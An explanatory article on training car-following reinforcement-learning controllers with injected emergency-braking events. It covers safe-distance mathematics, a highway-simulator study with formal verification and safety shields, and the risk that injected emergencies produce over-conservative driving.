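# Injecting worst-case events into reinforcement-learning training: safety gains and over-conservative policies

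## Why a driving policy trained in ordinary traffic fails in an emergency

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. It becomes good at the situations it meets often. Emergencies are rare, so a controller that drives smoothly through a long simulation may still hit the first car that brakes hard in front of it. One remedy is to make the simulator produce emergencies during training far more often than they would arise by themselves. However, a controller trained mostly on emergencies may continue to drive as if one were imminent, even in ordinary traffic.

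Much of the work on this remedy concerns car-following, the task of driving behind another vehicle in a single lane. The gap a careful driver needs in this task can be calculated from elementary mechanics, so researchers can compare the right behaviour with what the controller learned.

### Car-following as a learning problem

The *ego vehicle* is the car being trained, and the *lead vehicle* is the car directly ahead of it. The simulation advances in control rounds of, say, one second. In each round, the controller observes a *state*, here the gap between the cars and their speeds, and picks an *action*: brake, hold speed or accelerate. The simulator then moves both cars forward and returns a *reward* and the next state. A simple reward is proportional to the ego vehicle's speed, minus a large penalty if it crashes. An *episode* is a run from the starting positions to a crash or a time limit.

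The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network whose weights training adjusts. The return of an episode is the weighted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a crash six rounds away counts about half as much as a crash now.

Training optimises the policy for expected return, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trace the safety problem to the use of an expectation. The expectation is an average over episodes, weighted by how often the policy and simulator together generate them. If the simulator never generates a situation, it contributes nothing to the average, and the policy's behaviour there depends on how the network extrapolates from other situations.

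### The safe distance

How much room does the ego vehicle need? Suppose the lead vehicle, travelling at speed v_L, brakes at a constant deceleration b_L. It stops after v_L²/(2b_L) metres. The ego vehicle, at speed v_E, carries on for a reaction time ρ at constant speed and then brakes at b_E, so it stops after v_E·ρ + v_E²/(2b_E) metres. It avoids a collision if the gap at the outset is larger than the difference:

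safe distance = v_E·ρ + v_E²/(2b_E) − v_L²/(2b_L), or zero if this is negative.

If the ego vehicle brakes no harder than the lead vehicle, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so comparing the two stopping points is enough.

Suppose the ego vehicle and the lead vehicle are both travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², and the ego vehicle brakes equally hard after a one-second reaction time. Each car needs 62.5 m to brake to a halt, so the safe distance is the 25 m that the ego vehicle covers while reacting. During that second, the lead vehicle slows to 20 m/s and the gap shrinks by only 2.5 m. Over the next four seconds, the ego vehicle remains 5 m/s faster and the gap shrinks by another 20 m. It loses the last 2.5 m as the ego vehicle finishes stopping behind the stationary car. Nine tenths of the loss therefore comes after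 the ego vehicle has to start braking, and at that moment the situation still looks fairly harmless.

If the ego vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², its braking distance rises to about 104 m and the safe distance to about 67 m, even though the traffic is the same.

The best-known version of this calculation is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Their rear car may do something worse than hold its speed during the reaction time: it may accelerate, at up to a. This adds ½aρ² to the distance it covers while reacting, and it then has to brake from v_E + aρ instead of v_E:

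RSS distance = v_E·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_E + aρ)²/(2b_E) − v_L²/(2b_L), again with zero as the floor.

Setting a to zero gives back the simpler formula.

For a controller that chooses among a few actions, it is more useful to know which actions are still safe. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) derives a condition for each action from the same stopping points, and proves with a theorem prover that a car which meets these conditions never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. An action is safe if the ego vehicle can carry it out for one control round, brake from the next round onwards, and still stop short of the point where the lead vehicle would stop. The conditions below assume that both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, control rounds last one second, the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² and the ego vehicle accelerates at 5 m/s².

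| Action in this round | Gap needed if the ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² | Gap needed if it brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | any gap at all | about 42 m |
| Hold speed | 25 m | about 67 m |
| Accelerate | 55 m | 115 m |

The bottom row shows the RSS distance. A policy that holds its speed at a gap of 20 m has already made a mistake, even if the lead vehicle never brakes and no crash follows.

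All these numbers depend on how hard the lead vehicle may brake, which the ego vehicle cannot determine. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that assuming a high value covers more of what real cars might do but makes driving very defensive. Assuming infinitely strong braking removes the last term of the formula, which is equivalent to treating every car ahead as stationary. In the example, the simple safe distance then increases from 25 m to 87.5 m, and they point out that traffic could not flow normally under this assumption. They want regulators to set the value.

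### Why simulated traffic seldom brakes hard

A policy could learn these distances from experience if lead vehicles sometimes braked at full force. In many simulators they almost never do, because of the model that controls them.

The Intelligent Driver Model comes from traffic physics. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, developed it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways, and they list among its advantages that it is free of accidents. Each car adjusts its acceleration continuously:

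acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, s the gap ahead, and a the car's maximum acceleration. The first two terms pull the car up to its desired speed. The third slows it down when the gap falls towards a desired gap

s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv/(2√(ab)),

made up of a standstill distance s₀, a time headway T (1.6 seconds in the original paper), and a term that grows with the closing speed Δv. The constant b is a comfortable deceleration, 1.67 m/s².

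The closing-speed term makes the driving smooth. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v and distance s needs a constant deceleration of at least v²/(2s) to stop in time. Treiber and colleagues show that the model brakes at roughly the square of this required deceleration divided by b, the comfortable deceleration. At 25 m/s and 300 m from the obstacle, the car needs about 1.0 m/s² but applies 0.65, so the required deceleration rises as it gets closer. At 125 m it needs 2.5 m/s² and applies about 3.7, so the required deceleration falls. In both cases the deceleration settles near b. Stopping from 25 m/s at that rate takes 15 seconds and about 187 m, compared with 5 seconds and 62.5 m for an emergency brake at 5 m/s².

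The model's drivers can brake hard in response to danger, but they rarely put one another in danger. They see slow cars early and are never distracted, and at 25 m/s the headway term alone keeps them at least 40 m apart. In a line of such cars, a violent stop needs a cause outside the model, such as a badly chosen starting position or a reckless manoeuvre by the ego vehicle.

The Intelligent Driver Model controls the speed of the other cars in highway-env, an open-source highway simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* sets a comfortable acceleration of 3 m/s² and a maximum of 6 m/s², compared with 0.73 m/s² in the model's original paper, but the braking logic is similar. Prebet and colleagues trained a network in this simulator and attribute much of its failure to the model, which produced few examples of emergency braking to learn from. The network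 crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs in which the lead vehicle braked hard and the network's own brakes were at their weakest.

The policy's observations probably make matters worse. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues worked with ready-trained agents for the same simulator. They report that the observations consist of the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and of the four nearest vehicles ahead, up to 200 m, with no accelerations. One second into an emergency brake, a policy without memory therefore can't distinguish a lead vehicle that has slowed to 20 m/s from a car cruising at 20 m/s that it has caught up with. In ordinary traffic the lead vehicle is nearly always cruising, and holding speed for one more decision step does no harm, but in an emergency the ego vehicle travels another 25 m during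 that step.

### Too few samples, and a crash that costs too little

A driving policy trained in ordinary traffic fails in an emergency for two separate reasons, and training for longer would address only one of them, the shortage of data.

If an episode ends in a crash with probability p, it takes on average 1/p episodes to see one, and no algorithm that learns from sampled episodes can avoid this. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, show that the episodes in between also make learning harder. A learning algorithm improves the network by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, and it averages this estimate over a batch of samples. Suppose that only a fraction ρ_B of the samples, the safety-critical ones, carry any information about safety. The others contribute zero on average, but each adds noise. Liu and Feng prove that the variance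 of the estimate is then at least 1/ρ_B times what it would be if the algorithm used only the critical samples. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. The problem gets worse as the policy becomes safer, because it then meets fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

The theorem depends on two idealised assumptions. The first is that the size of a sample's gradient does not depend on whether the sample is critical, which Liu and Feng consider roughly true early in training, when the weights are still close to random. The second is that ordinary samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Liu and Feng justify this for a different task, training the surrounding cars to provoke accidents. When a policy also earns reward for speed, ordinary samples do contribute, mostly by pushing it to drive faster. The factor of a million is therefore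 best taken to describe only the safety part of what the policy has to learn.

Liu and Feng (2022) note in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the paper, that the critical samples must include near-misses, in which the car got out of trouble. More crashes alone would not supply the missing information, because the algorithm learns from them only what to avoid. It needs the successful escapes to learn what works.

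The other difficulty is that the reward may penalize rare accidents too little, which unlimited data would not fix. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2016) describe this with a reward that lies between −1 and 1 for an episode without an accident and equals −r for an episode with one. If accidents occur with probability p, they lower the expected return by about p·r. Suppose a bold policy earns 0.1 more than a careful one in episodes without a crash, but crashes once in 10,000 episodes and receives a penalty of 100 when it does. The crashes lower its average return by about 0.01, so it still has the higher expected return, and an ideal learner would choose it.

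Raising the crash penalty above 1,000 makes the careful policy score higher, but it also makes the return noisier. The variance of the return grows roughly as p·r², where p is the accident probability and r the penalty, so in this example raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 increases the crash contribution to the variance from 1 to 100. The noise then has a standard deviation of 10, and it takes about 10,000 episodes to bring the noise in the average down to 0.1, the size of the difference between the two policies. For the accident probability that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider, one in a billion, the penalty would have to exceed a billion. Raising the penalty therefore worsens the shortage of samples. They concluded that safety should not depend on the reward at all, and proposed that the learned part of the system express only preferences, such as a target speed or which cars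 to overtake, while a planner that does not learn enforces hard limits.

### Injecting the event

*Event injection* changes p but not the penalty. The designer makes a chosen hazardous event happen more often in training than it normally would. The *injection probability* is the chance that the event begins in a given control round, and the *persistence* is how long it lasts. Prebet and colleagues retrained their controller in traffic where a car had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency brake in each round and then kept braking. Persistence matters because it affects how much of the 25 m in the worked example disappears. A brake that lasts one second takes only a few metres out of the gap before the lead vehicle recovers, so a policy can avoid a crash at distances where a full stop would cause one.

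Injecting emergencies into training addresses both difficulties. It gives the learner samples of emergencies, and it changes the objective. If an emergency occurs in one episode out of ten and the bold policy crashes every time, a penalty of 100 per crash lowers its return by an average of 10 per episode, far more than its advantage of 0.1.

Injecting an emergency into one training episode in ten deliberately overestimates how often emergencies happen. The policy will then drive much more slowly in the other nine episodes if that slightly improves its chances in the tenth. Liu and Feng warn in the 2022 version that overestimating the probability of dangerous behaviour by other road users leads to over-conservative decisions, and that underestimating it leads to unexpected failures.

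Here, a policy is *over-conservative* if it gives up performance for caution that the stated worst case does not require. Suppose the worst case is a lead vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s², and the ego vehicle has equally good brakes. At 25 m/s, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 25 m, so a policy that keeps 87.5 m is over-conservative. If the lead vehicle could stop instantly, 87.5 m would be the correct gap.

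Like event injection, corrupting the observations makes training harder, but it calls for different behaviour. An example is a false report that the lead vehicle is braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate sensing errors from planning errors in their 2017 paper, and the distinction also matters for training. In an injected emergency, the observation is true and the policy should act on it at once. When readings may be false, the policy has to learn how far to trust them, and a prompt full brake may be the wrong response.

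The other method is to vary physical parameters, such as tyre grip or brake strength, at random from episode to episode. This changes the safe distance without making other road users behave dangerously. For example, when the ego vehicle's braking drops from 5 to 3 m/s², the safe distance rises from 25 m to 67 m. A policy that cannot observe its own braking strength must always keep the larger gap to be safe in every episode, so it will seem timid to an observer who knows that the brakes are good in the current one.

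## A highway controller trained with a 15 per cent chance of emergency braking

Prebet and colleagues were trying to prove that a driving network could never hit the car ahead. They found their first network unsafe, so they changed several things about the training, including adding a 15 per cent chance of emergency braking, and tried again. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the injected braking, because the other changes could also have helped. The retrained network completed 1,000 simulated emergency runs without a crash, but when they searched mathematically for every situation in which it picks an unsafe action, they found thousands.

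Prebet and colleagues published their results at ABZ 2025, a conference in Düsseldorf on mathematical methods for designing and checking software. They worked on the conference's shared task, which was to make a car drive safely on a highway. The task came with a written specification, a configuration of the highway-env simulator and several pre-trained agents.

### How the simulator departed from the specification

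In the specification, the brake action slows the car. The supplied agents' actions instead raise or lower a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a simple low-level controller then brings the car to that speed. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and its target is 20 m/s, an agent that "brakes" lowers the target to 15 m/s, and the car speeds up. A proof that relies on braking to slow the car cannot apply to such an agent. Prebet and colleagues therefore changed the simulator's settings so that the network directly chooses full braking, no acceleration or full acceleration. They trained a new network with these actions and left the other settings at their defaults.

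Three further differences made the simulator milder than the specification. The specification allows the ego vehicle's brakes to vary in strength, but in the simulator they always work at full strength. It allows the lead vehicle to brake as hard as it can at any time, but the Intelligent Driver Model, which controls the other cars, rarely makes them brake that hard. The simulator also seems to start its runs from only a small subset of the situations the specification permits. Training there does little to prepare a policy for the rest.

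Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They acknowledge that they treated the specification as correct throughout. When a mathematical model and a simulator differ, the model may be wrong, and other projects may have no written specification to show which is right.

### The controller trained in ordinary traffic

The new network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and trained for 20,000 steps. In 1,000 runs of ordinary traffic, it never crashed and earned an average reward of 17.63. In an emergency test, where the lead vehicle braked hard and the ego vehicle had the weakest brakes the specification allows, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs and its average reward fell to 5.44.

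The crashes were avoidable, because every run started from a recoverable state, one from which braking at once prevents a collision whatever the lead vehicle does. In the notation of the safe-distance formula, a state is recoverable if

v_E²/(2b_E) − v_L²/(2b_L) < gap,

where b_E is the weakest braking that the ego vehicle can count on and b_L is the strongest braking the lead vehicle can manage. The reaction time drops out because the controller can brake in the current round.

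The emergency test differs from ordinary traffic in two ways, however, and both contributed to the 996 crashes. The lead vehicle brakes hard, which the network had seldom seen, and the ego vehicle's brakes are weaker than any the network had driven with. At 25 m/s, holding speed at a gap of 40 m is safe with brakes of 5 m/s² but not with brakes of 3 m/s². Even a policy that had learned to make emergency stops in the default simulator could therefore crash in this test. Prebet and colleagues note that the network had learned to rely on full braking power. They did not test a hard-braking lead vehicle with the ego vehicle's brakes at full power, so we cannot tell from their figures how many of the 996 crashes were due solely to the lack of emergencies in training.

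### Retraining with emergency brakes

For the second network, Prebet and colleagues injected emergency brakes into the traffic. Each control round had a 15 per cent chance of triggering one, and a brake was not released once it had begun. They wanted the network to meet the worst case often, above all in situations where it could still avoid a crash.

For that reason they also changed the starting positions so that 80 per cent of the episodes began in a recoverable state. From any other state, the lead vehicle can force a crash whatever the ego vehicle does. Liu and Feng pointed out that a learner needs successful escapes, which such episodes cannot provide.

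It is not entirely clear which cars could start an emergency brake. The published description refers to "a car", but the slides by Prebet and colleagues refer to "Front Car". If each of four cars ahead had its own 15 per cent chance, at least one would start braking in 48 per cent of rounds, rather than 15. The lead vehicle alone is the likelier reading, because the slides are more specific and the safety proof behind the study also concerns the ego vehicle and one other car.

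The second network was much smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons. Prebet and colleagues kept it small because they wanted to verify it completely, and verification time grows exponentially with network size. They trained it for up to 40,000 steps and kept the best-performing version, which came after 22,000. To simplify the task, they also assumed that the ego vehicle always brakes at 5 m/s², as hard as the lead vehicle.

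In 1,000 runs with a hard-braking lead vehicle, this emergency-trained controller had no crashes and an average reward of 16.08.

| | Ordinary-traffic controller | Emergency-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brakes in training | rare | 15% chance per round, then continuing |
| Starting states in training | simulator's default | 80% recoverable |
| Hidden layers | two of 256 neurons | two of 16 neurons |
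| Training steps | 20,000 | best version after 22,000, of up to 40,000 |
| Ego vehicle's brakes in the emergency test | weakest allowed | full, 5 m/s² |
| Crashes in 1,000 emergency runs | 996 | 0 |
| Average reward in the emergency test | 5.44 | 16.08 |
| Average reward in ordinary traffic | 17.63 | not reported |

### Several changes at once

The table shows why it would be a mistake to credit the injected braking with the fall from 996 crashes to none.

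The difference in brakes probably matters most. With equal brakes and equal speeds, a car that starts braking in the same round as the car ahead stops in time from any gap. If its own brakes are weaker, at 3 m/s², it needs a gap of about 42 m at 25 m/s. The emergency-trained controller therefore faced a test in which a late reaction was less likely to cause a crash. But stronger brakes also make more states recoverable, including some with very short gaps, so a test that draws its starting positions from all recoverable states may begin closer to the car ahead. It is unclear how far these two effects offset each other, but they mean the two crash counts are not directly comparable.

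The network could have learned a good deal from the starting positions, even without any injected event. A car that starts an episode close behind a slower one has to brake even if the slower car keeps a steady speed. Starting many episodes this way gives the network braking practice that the default simulator seldom provides.

The size of the network could have helped or hurt. A small network can represent only a fairly simple boundary between the states where it brakes and those where it doesn't, which may work better in unfamiliar states. Training time probably explains little, since the best version came after only 2,000 more steps than the ordinary-traffic controller had. But Prebet and colleagues chose that version as the best of a longer run, and selecting the best version can itself raise the score. They also report only one network trained under each set of conditions. Part of the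 difference may be luck, because reinforcement learning often produces noticeably different policies from different random starting weights.

Injection may still account for most of the improvement, because the controller trained in ordinary traffic had rarely encountered a lead vehicle braking hard, and injection supplies that experience. A test would train the 16-neuron network with and without the 15 per cent chance of emergency braking, keep the starting positions and brakes the same, and repeat both versions with several random seeds. The existing experiment supports only the claim that the changes together produced a controller that survived a sample of emergencies.

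### Caution in ordinary traffic

A controller could pass the emergency test by driving slowly and staying far behind every other car. It is unknown whether the emergency-trained controller does this, because Prebet and colleagues scored it only under emergency braking. Neither the text of their study nor the slides they presented on 12 June 2025 give its reward in ordinary traffic, so it cannot be compared with the reward of 17.63 in the same traffic to check for over-caution.

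When Prebet and colleagues added a safety check to the ordinary-traffic controller, it scored 16.47 in the emergency test with the weakest brakes. The emergency-trained controller scored 16.08 with full brakes. Better brakes should allow faster driving, so the lower score is faint evidence that the emergency-trained controller drove more slowly than it needed to. The difference could equally come from different starting positions, or from a small network that chose worse actions for reasons unrelated to caution.

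The reward is also a poor measure of over-caution. In the emergency test the lead vehicle presumably stops, and the ego vehicle has to stop behind it. Stopping from 25 m/s takes about five seconds at full braking, and Bombarda and colleagues report that each run in the case study lasts 40 seconds. A car that stood still for most of its run would then have earned 93 per cent of what a car in flowing traffic earned (16.47 against 17.63). If so, most of the reward comes from not crashing and only a little from making progress. An over-cautious controller might lose half its speed in ordinary traffic but only one point of reward. Distance travelled or average gap would be a better measure.

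Bombarda and colleagues did measure distance for the supplied agents. The standard single-lane agent, trained in ordinary traffic, covered an average of 0.97 km in 100 seconds, or about 35 km/h. They found that it slows to a standstill once it sees no vehicle ahead. When they added a rule that made the car speed up whenever the gap was well above the safe distance, it covered 1.44 km, still without a crash in 50 runs. The original agent was too cautious even though its training included no injected emergencies. Showing that injection made an emergency-trained controller slow would therefore require comparing its speed with that of an otherwise identical controller trained without injection.

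LS-Lab (2025), the software repository for the study, has offered its complete code since March 2025, so other researchers could run the missing test.

### Checking a network against a proof

Simulated runs can expose failures in a controller, but some situations always go untested, so the runs can't prove that it is safe. Prebet and colleagues split the safety proof into a part about the cars, which a theorem prover can handle, and a part about the network, which needs a different tool.

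The part about cars starts from a mathematical model of two vehicles. The other car may choose any acceleration from its hardest braking to its strongest acceleration, and may change it at any moment. The ego vehicle may also choose freely, but only at its decision times, and only if its choice passes a safety condition, the same condition that gives the minimum gap for each action. If the choice fails, the model makes the ego vehicle brake. Both cars then move according to the ordinary laws of motion until the next decision. Prebet and colleagues proved the statement

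recoverable → [model] no collision

in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of the model", however long. The proof rests on an induction: from a recoverable state, an action that passes the condition always leads to another recoverable state. If this holds for one round, it holds for a million. They proved a matching statement for a car approaching from behind, but checked the networks only against cars ahead.

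Nothing in this proof involves a neural network. To connect the two, they used a method called ModelPlex to turn the model into a formula about a single decision. Its variables are the positions and speeds that the network receives and the three scores that it returns, one for each action. The car carries out the action with the highest score. The remaining task is a search for a state that meets two conditions:

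1. The state is recoverable.
2. The action with the highest score fails the safety condition.

If no such state exists, the proof guarantees that the network keeps the car in recoverable states forever, but even one such state voids that guarantee.

One such counterexample is the earlier case of a policy that keeps the car at 25 m/s with a gap of 20 m and brakes that can slow it at 5 m/s². Braking would still be safe at that distance, but holding speed safely requires a gap of at least 25 m.

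Such states can't all be tested one by one, because speeds and positions vary continuously. NCubeV, the program that Prebet and colleagues used, checks whole regions instead. Each neuron in these networks either passes its input on or returns zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network's scores are linear functions of its inputs, and the program can check all such inputs together. Shrinking the network mattered because 512 hidden neurons allow up to 2⁵¹² combinations of switches, while 32 allow at most 2³², although most combinations never occur. The theorem prover needed less than two minutes for each of its proofs about the cars, whereas listing the counterexamples for one network took hours.

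### Thousands of unsafe regions

Neither network passed. The program returned 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour for the controller trained in ordinary traffic and 11,059 for the one trained with emergency braking. Prebet and colleagues then started simulations from sample states in these regions and counted how many ended in a crash.

| | Ordinary-traffic controller | Emergency-trained controller |
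|---|---|---|
| Cars ahead of the ego vehicle | one | one to four |
| Brakes assumed for the ego vehicle | may be weaker than the lead vehicle's | 5 m/s², as strong as the lead vehicle's |
| Time to list all regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Simulated crashes in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes with a braking lead vehicle | 3,593 | 8,713 |

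Neither the regions nor the crashes show whether the emergency training made the network safer, although the regions might suggest that it became somewhat safer and the crashes that it became far more dangerous.

Prebet and colleagues checked the ordinary-traffic controller with one car ahead and the emergency-trained controller with up to four. They assumed that each additional car was faster than the one behind it, so it posed no threat. But each one adds inputs to which the network may respond badly. For example, a network can react to a harmless car in the distance by accelerating towards a dangerous one nearby, which cannot happen with only one car ahead.

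The assumed braking also changed which states count as recoverable and which actions count as safe. The number of regions depends on how finely a network divides its inputs. The same broad mistake may be split across hundreds of small regions in a large network but fill a single region in a small one. The count doesn't measure how much of the road the mistakes cover or how often a car would encounter them. The crash counts have the same problem because the simulations started from these regions.

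The emergency-trained controller did not crash in 1,000 emergency runs, but it crashed 8,713 times in other simulations with the same kind of lead vehicle and the same brakes. The results differed because of the starting situations. For the 1,000 runs, Prebet and colleagues had the simulator generate starting positions, discarded those that were not recoverable, and reduced the density of traffic to get enough usable ones. The 8,713 crashes came from simulations that they started in situations where the network was known to choose badly.

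Zero crashes in 1,000 test runs does not rule out a crash rate of about one in 330 emergencies. If the true probability of a crash were 0.3 per cent per run, 1,000 runs would still pass without a crash about one time in twenty. This estimate applies only to starting positions drawn in the same way, so the test sets no upper limit on the crash rate in situations that the simulator never generates.

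The ego vehicle can hit a slower car that never brakes, which helps explain the 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic, where cars rarely brake hard. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s towards a car doing a steady 10 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s², it closes 40 m of the gap before the speeds match. A network that holds its speed until the gap is shorter than that will crash, however the other driver is modelled. The regions contain many states in which the network fails to brake, and some of them must be of this kind.

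These crashes also show that the emergency-trained controller is not too cautious in these regions, since an overly cautious policy would brake early and seldom hit a steadily moving car. It may still be too cautious in other regions, but the search was not designed to detect that, because a needless brake always passes the safety condition. A reversed search could look for states in which accelerating is provably safe but the network brakes anyway. This would map over-caution as the original search mapped danger, though a car already at its proper speed would need separate treatment.

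### Crashes that braking should have prevented

Prebet and colleagues asked whether the ego vehicle could have avoided these crashes by braking. Braking would have prevented all 538 of the ordinary-traffic controller's crashes in ordinary traffic. But 181 of the emergency-trained controller's crashes in ordinary traffic, and 40 of its crashes with a braking lead vehicle, still happened when the ego vehicle braked at once, which was impossible according to the proof.

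They traced the contradiction to how the simulator moves the cars. In the proof, speed and position change continuously, but the simulator uses Euler's method, which moves a car at its current speed for a short time step before updating the speed. A braking car therefore travels slightly too far in each step. Over a complete stop from speed v with time steps of length Δt, the excess adds up to v·Δt/2.

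If both cars start at the same speed, the surplus distance is the same for both and the gap is unaffected. If the ego vehicle is 10 m/s faster and the simulator takes ten steps per second, the ego vehicle ends up half a metre closer to the lead vehicle than it would in reality. It then hits the lead vehicle when it should have stopped 30 cm short. At 100 steps per second, the error shrinks to 5 cm and the ego vehicle stops in time. Prebet and colleagues show an example with these two step lengths.

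The coarse time step explains few of the crashes that the network itself caused, since almost all of them remained when the simulation used a finer step. Braking would have prevented 96 per cent of the network's crashes in ordinary traffic and more than 99 per cent of those with a braking lead vehicle. The coarse steps matter more for training, because a learner that brakes correctly at the edge of the recoverable states and still crashes is penalised for the right action. It may then learn to keep a slightly larger gap than the real physics requires. Nobody measured this effect here, and with errors of half a metre it is probably small.

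The proof also treats numbers as exact, but a real car's computer rounds them to finite precision. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses guarantees that hold despite this rounding.

### Shields around the ordinary-traffic controller

The safety condition used to identify a bad decision in advance can also be used to block it on the road. A *shield* checks each action before the car carries it out. Prebet and colleagues put two kinds of shield around the ordinary-traffic controller without retraining it.

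VeriPhy executes the network's action if it meets the safety condition and brakes otherwise. Justified Speculative Control removes the unsafe actions and lets the network choose among the rest. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², the gap between them is 40 m, and the network's first choice is to accelerate. Accelerating requires a gap of 55 m, so both shields block it. VeriPhy then brakes, while Justified Speculative Control lets the network choose between braking and holding speed, which requires a gap of only 25 m.

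| Ordinary-traffic controller | Reward in ordinary traffic | Reward with a braking lead vehicle | Crashes in 1,000 braking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 17.63 | 5.44 | 996 |
| VeriPhy | 16.72 | 16.47 | 0 |
| Justified Speculative Control | 17.63 | 16.47 | 0 |

Both shields prevented every crash, even with the weakest brakes. In ordinary traffic, VeriPhy reduced the reward by about 5 per cent, while Justified Speculative Control caused no reduction detectable in the figures. Part of this gap is probably because Justified Speculative Control sometimes let the car hold its speed instead of braking. Prebet and colleagues report that the car did so in 6.3 per cent of time steps, and never under VeriPhy.

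On these numbers, the shielded controller is better documented than the emergency-trained one. It survived emergencies with weaker brakes, and its performance in ordinary traffic is known. But a shield needs accurate values for the gap and both speeds, and a correct limit on how hard the lead vehicle can brake, all of which the simulator supplied. A policy trained on injected emergencies does not apply the shield's formula while driving, although its designer had to decide how hard the injected braking should be.

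The guarantee also depends on the world behaving like the model, and the simulator did so only approximately. Justified Speculative Control normally checks whether the last movement of the cars agrees with the model, and switches the shield off if it doesn't. In early experiments, the simulator disagreed with the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most situations, so Prebet and colleagues reduced it to checking whether the current state is recoverable. They also had to widen the permitted range of speeds, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the maximum. The absence of crashes in the simulator is therefore partly a test result, like the emergency-trained controller's clean record, although unlike that record it is also supported by a proof.

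Bombarda and colleagues built a simpler shield for the supplied agents, and their results show how much the performance lost to a shield depends on the policy it is applied to. One of their rules brakes whenever the gap is below the RSS distance. A stricter rule, which they call "super safe", computes this distance as if the ego vehicle were at top speed and the lead vehicle were stationary. With a top speed of 40 m/s, one-second rounds, and acceleration and braking of 5 m/s², the threshold is 245 m. The agents can see other cars only within 200 m, so the rule would brake whenever a car is in view.

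They tried both rules on the standard agent and on an agent that had earned rewards for causing collisions. The distances below are averages over 50 runs of up to 100 seconds each, in a single lane with one decision per second.

| Shield | Standard agent | Collision-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km, no crash | 0.08 km, 50 crashes |
| Brake below the RSS distance | 0.89 km, no crash | 1.47 km, no crash |
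| Brake below the "super safe" distance | 0.08 km, no crash | 1.34 km, no crash |

Under the stricter rule, the collision-seeking agent drove 9 per cent less distance than under the ordinary RSS rule, and the standard agent drove 91 per cent less. Bombarda and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents behave when no car is in view and the shield is inactive. The collision-seeking agent accelerates as soon as the shield deactivates, and catches up. The standard agent slows to a stop when it sees no car ahead, and the stricter rule brings it to that point sooner. The cautious shield and cautious policy together produced a car that barely moved. All three versions of the standard agent had a perfect safety record, so crash counts alone would not have revealed how little it moved.

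Bombarda and colleagues also verified their shield formally, but they proved only that it orders the car to slow down whenever the gap is too short. They did not prove that slowing down then prevents a collision, which Prebet and colleagues did prove for their model. In multi-lane traffic, the shielded collision-seeking agent crashed once. It could observe only the four nearest cars ahead, which did not include the one in its own lane until it was overtaking another vehicle. By then, with one decision per second, it was too late to stop. With two decisions per second, the shielded agent completed 100 runs without a crash.

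## How injection probability and persistence change what is learned

Prebet and colleagues report results for one injection probability, 15 per cent per round, and one persistence, braking that never ended. We cannot tell from their results what the network would have learned if the probability had been 1 per cent, or if the lead vehicle had braked for two seconds and then driven on. We can work out part of the answer with simple arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that two cars travel at 25 m/s, both can brake at 5 m/s², and an episode lasts 40 rounds of one second. The rewards used below are also illustrative.

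### How often an emergency begins

If a brake begins with probability p in each round, the average wait is 1/p rounds, and the chance that n rounds pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability per round | Average wait | 40-round episodes with no emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 rounds | 96% |
| 1% | 100 rounds | 67% |
| 5% | 20 rounds | 13% |
| 15% | 6.7 rounds | 0.15% |
| 48% | 2.1 rounds | practically none |

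With an injection probability of 15 per cent, almost every training episode includes a worst-case event, whereas at 1 per cent two thirds of episodes contain only ordinary traffic. The bottom row applies when each of four cars ahead has a separate 15 per cent chance of triggering an event.

How often emergencies begin also depends on the length of a round. If a designer shortened it to half a second and left the probability at 15 per cent per round, the chance of an emergency beginning in any given second would rise to 28 per cent. To keep the original rate, the designer would have to lower the probability to 7.8 per cent per round.

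### How long it lasts

The lead vehicle needs five consecutive rounds of braking to stop from 25 m/s. Suppose it has a 0.15 probability of braking in each round, drawn independently. The probability that it brakes in all of five given rounds is 0.15⁵, or about 0.00008, and only about one 40-round episode in 430 contains a full stop. The learner instead sees brief braking pulses, most of them one second long.

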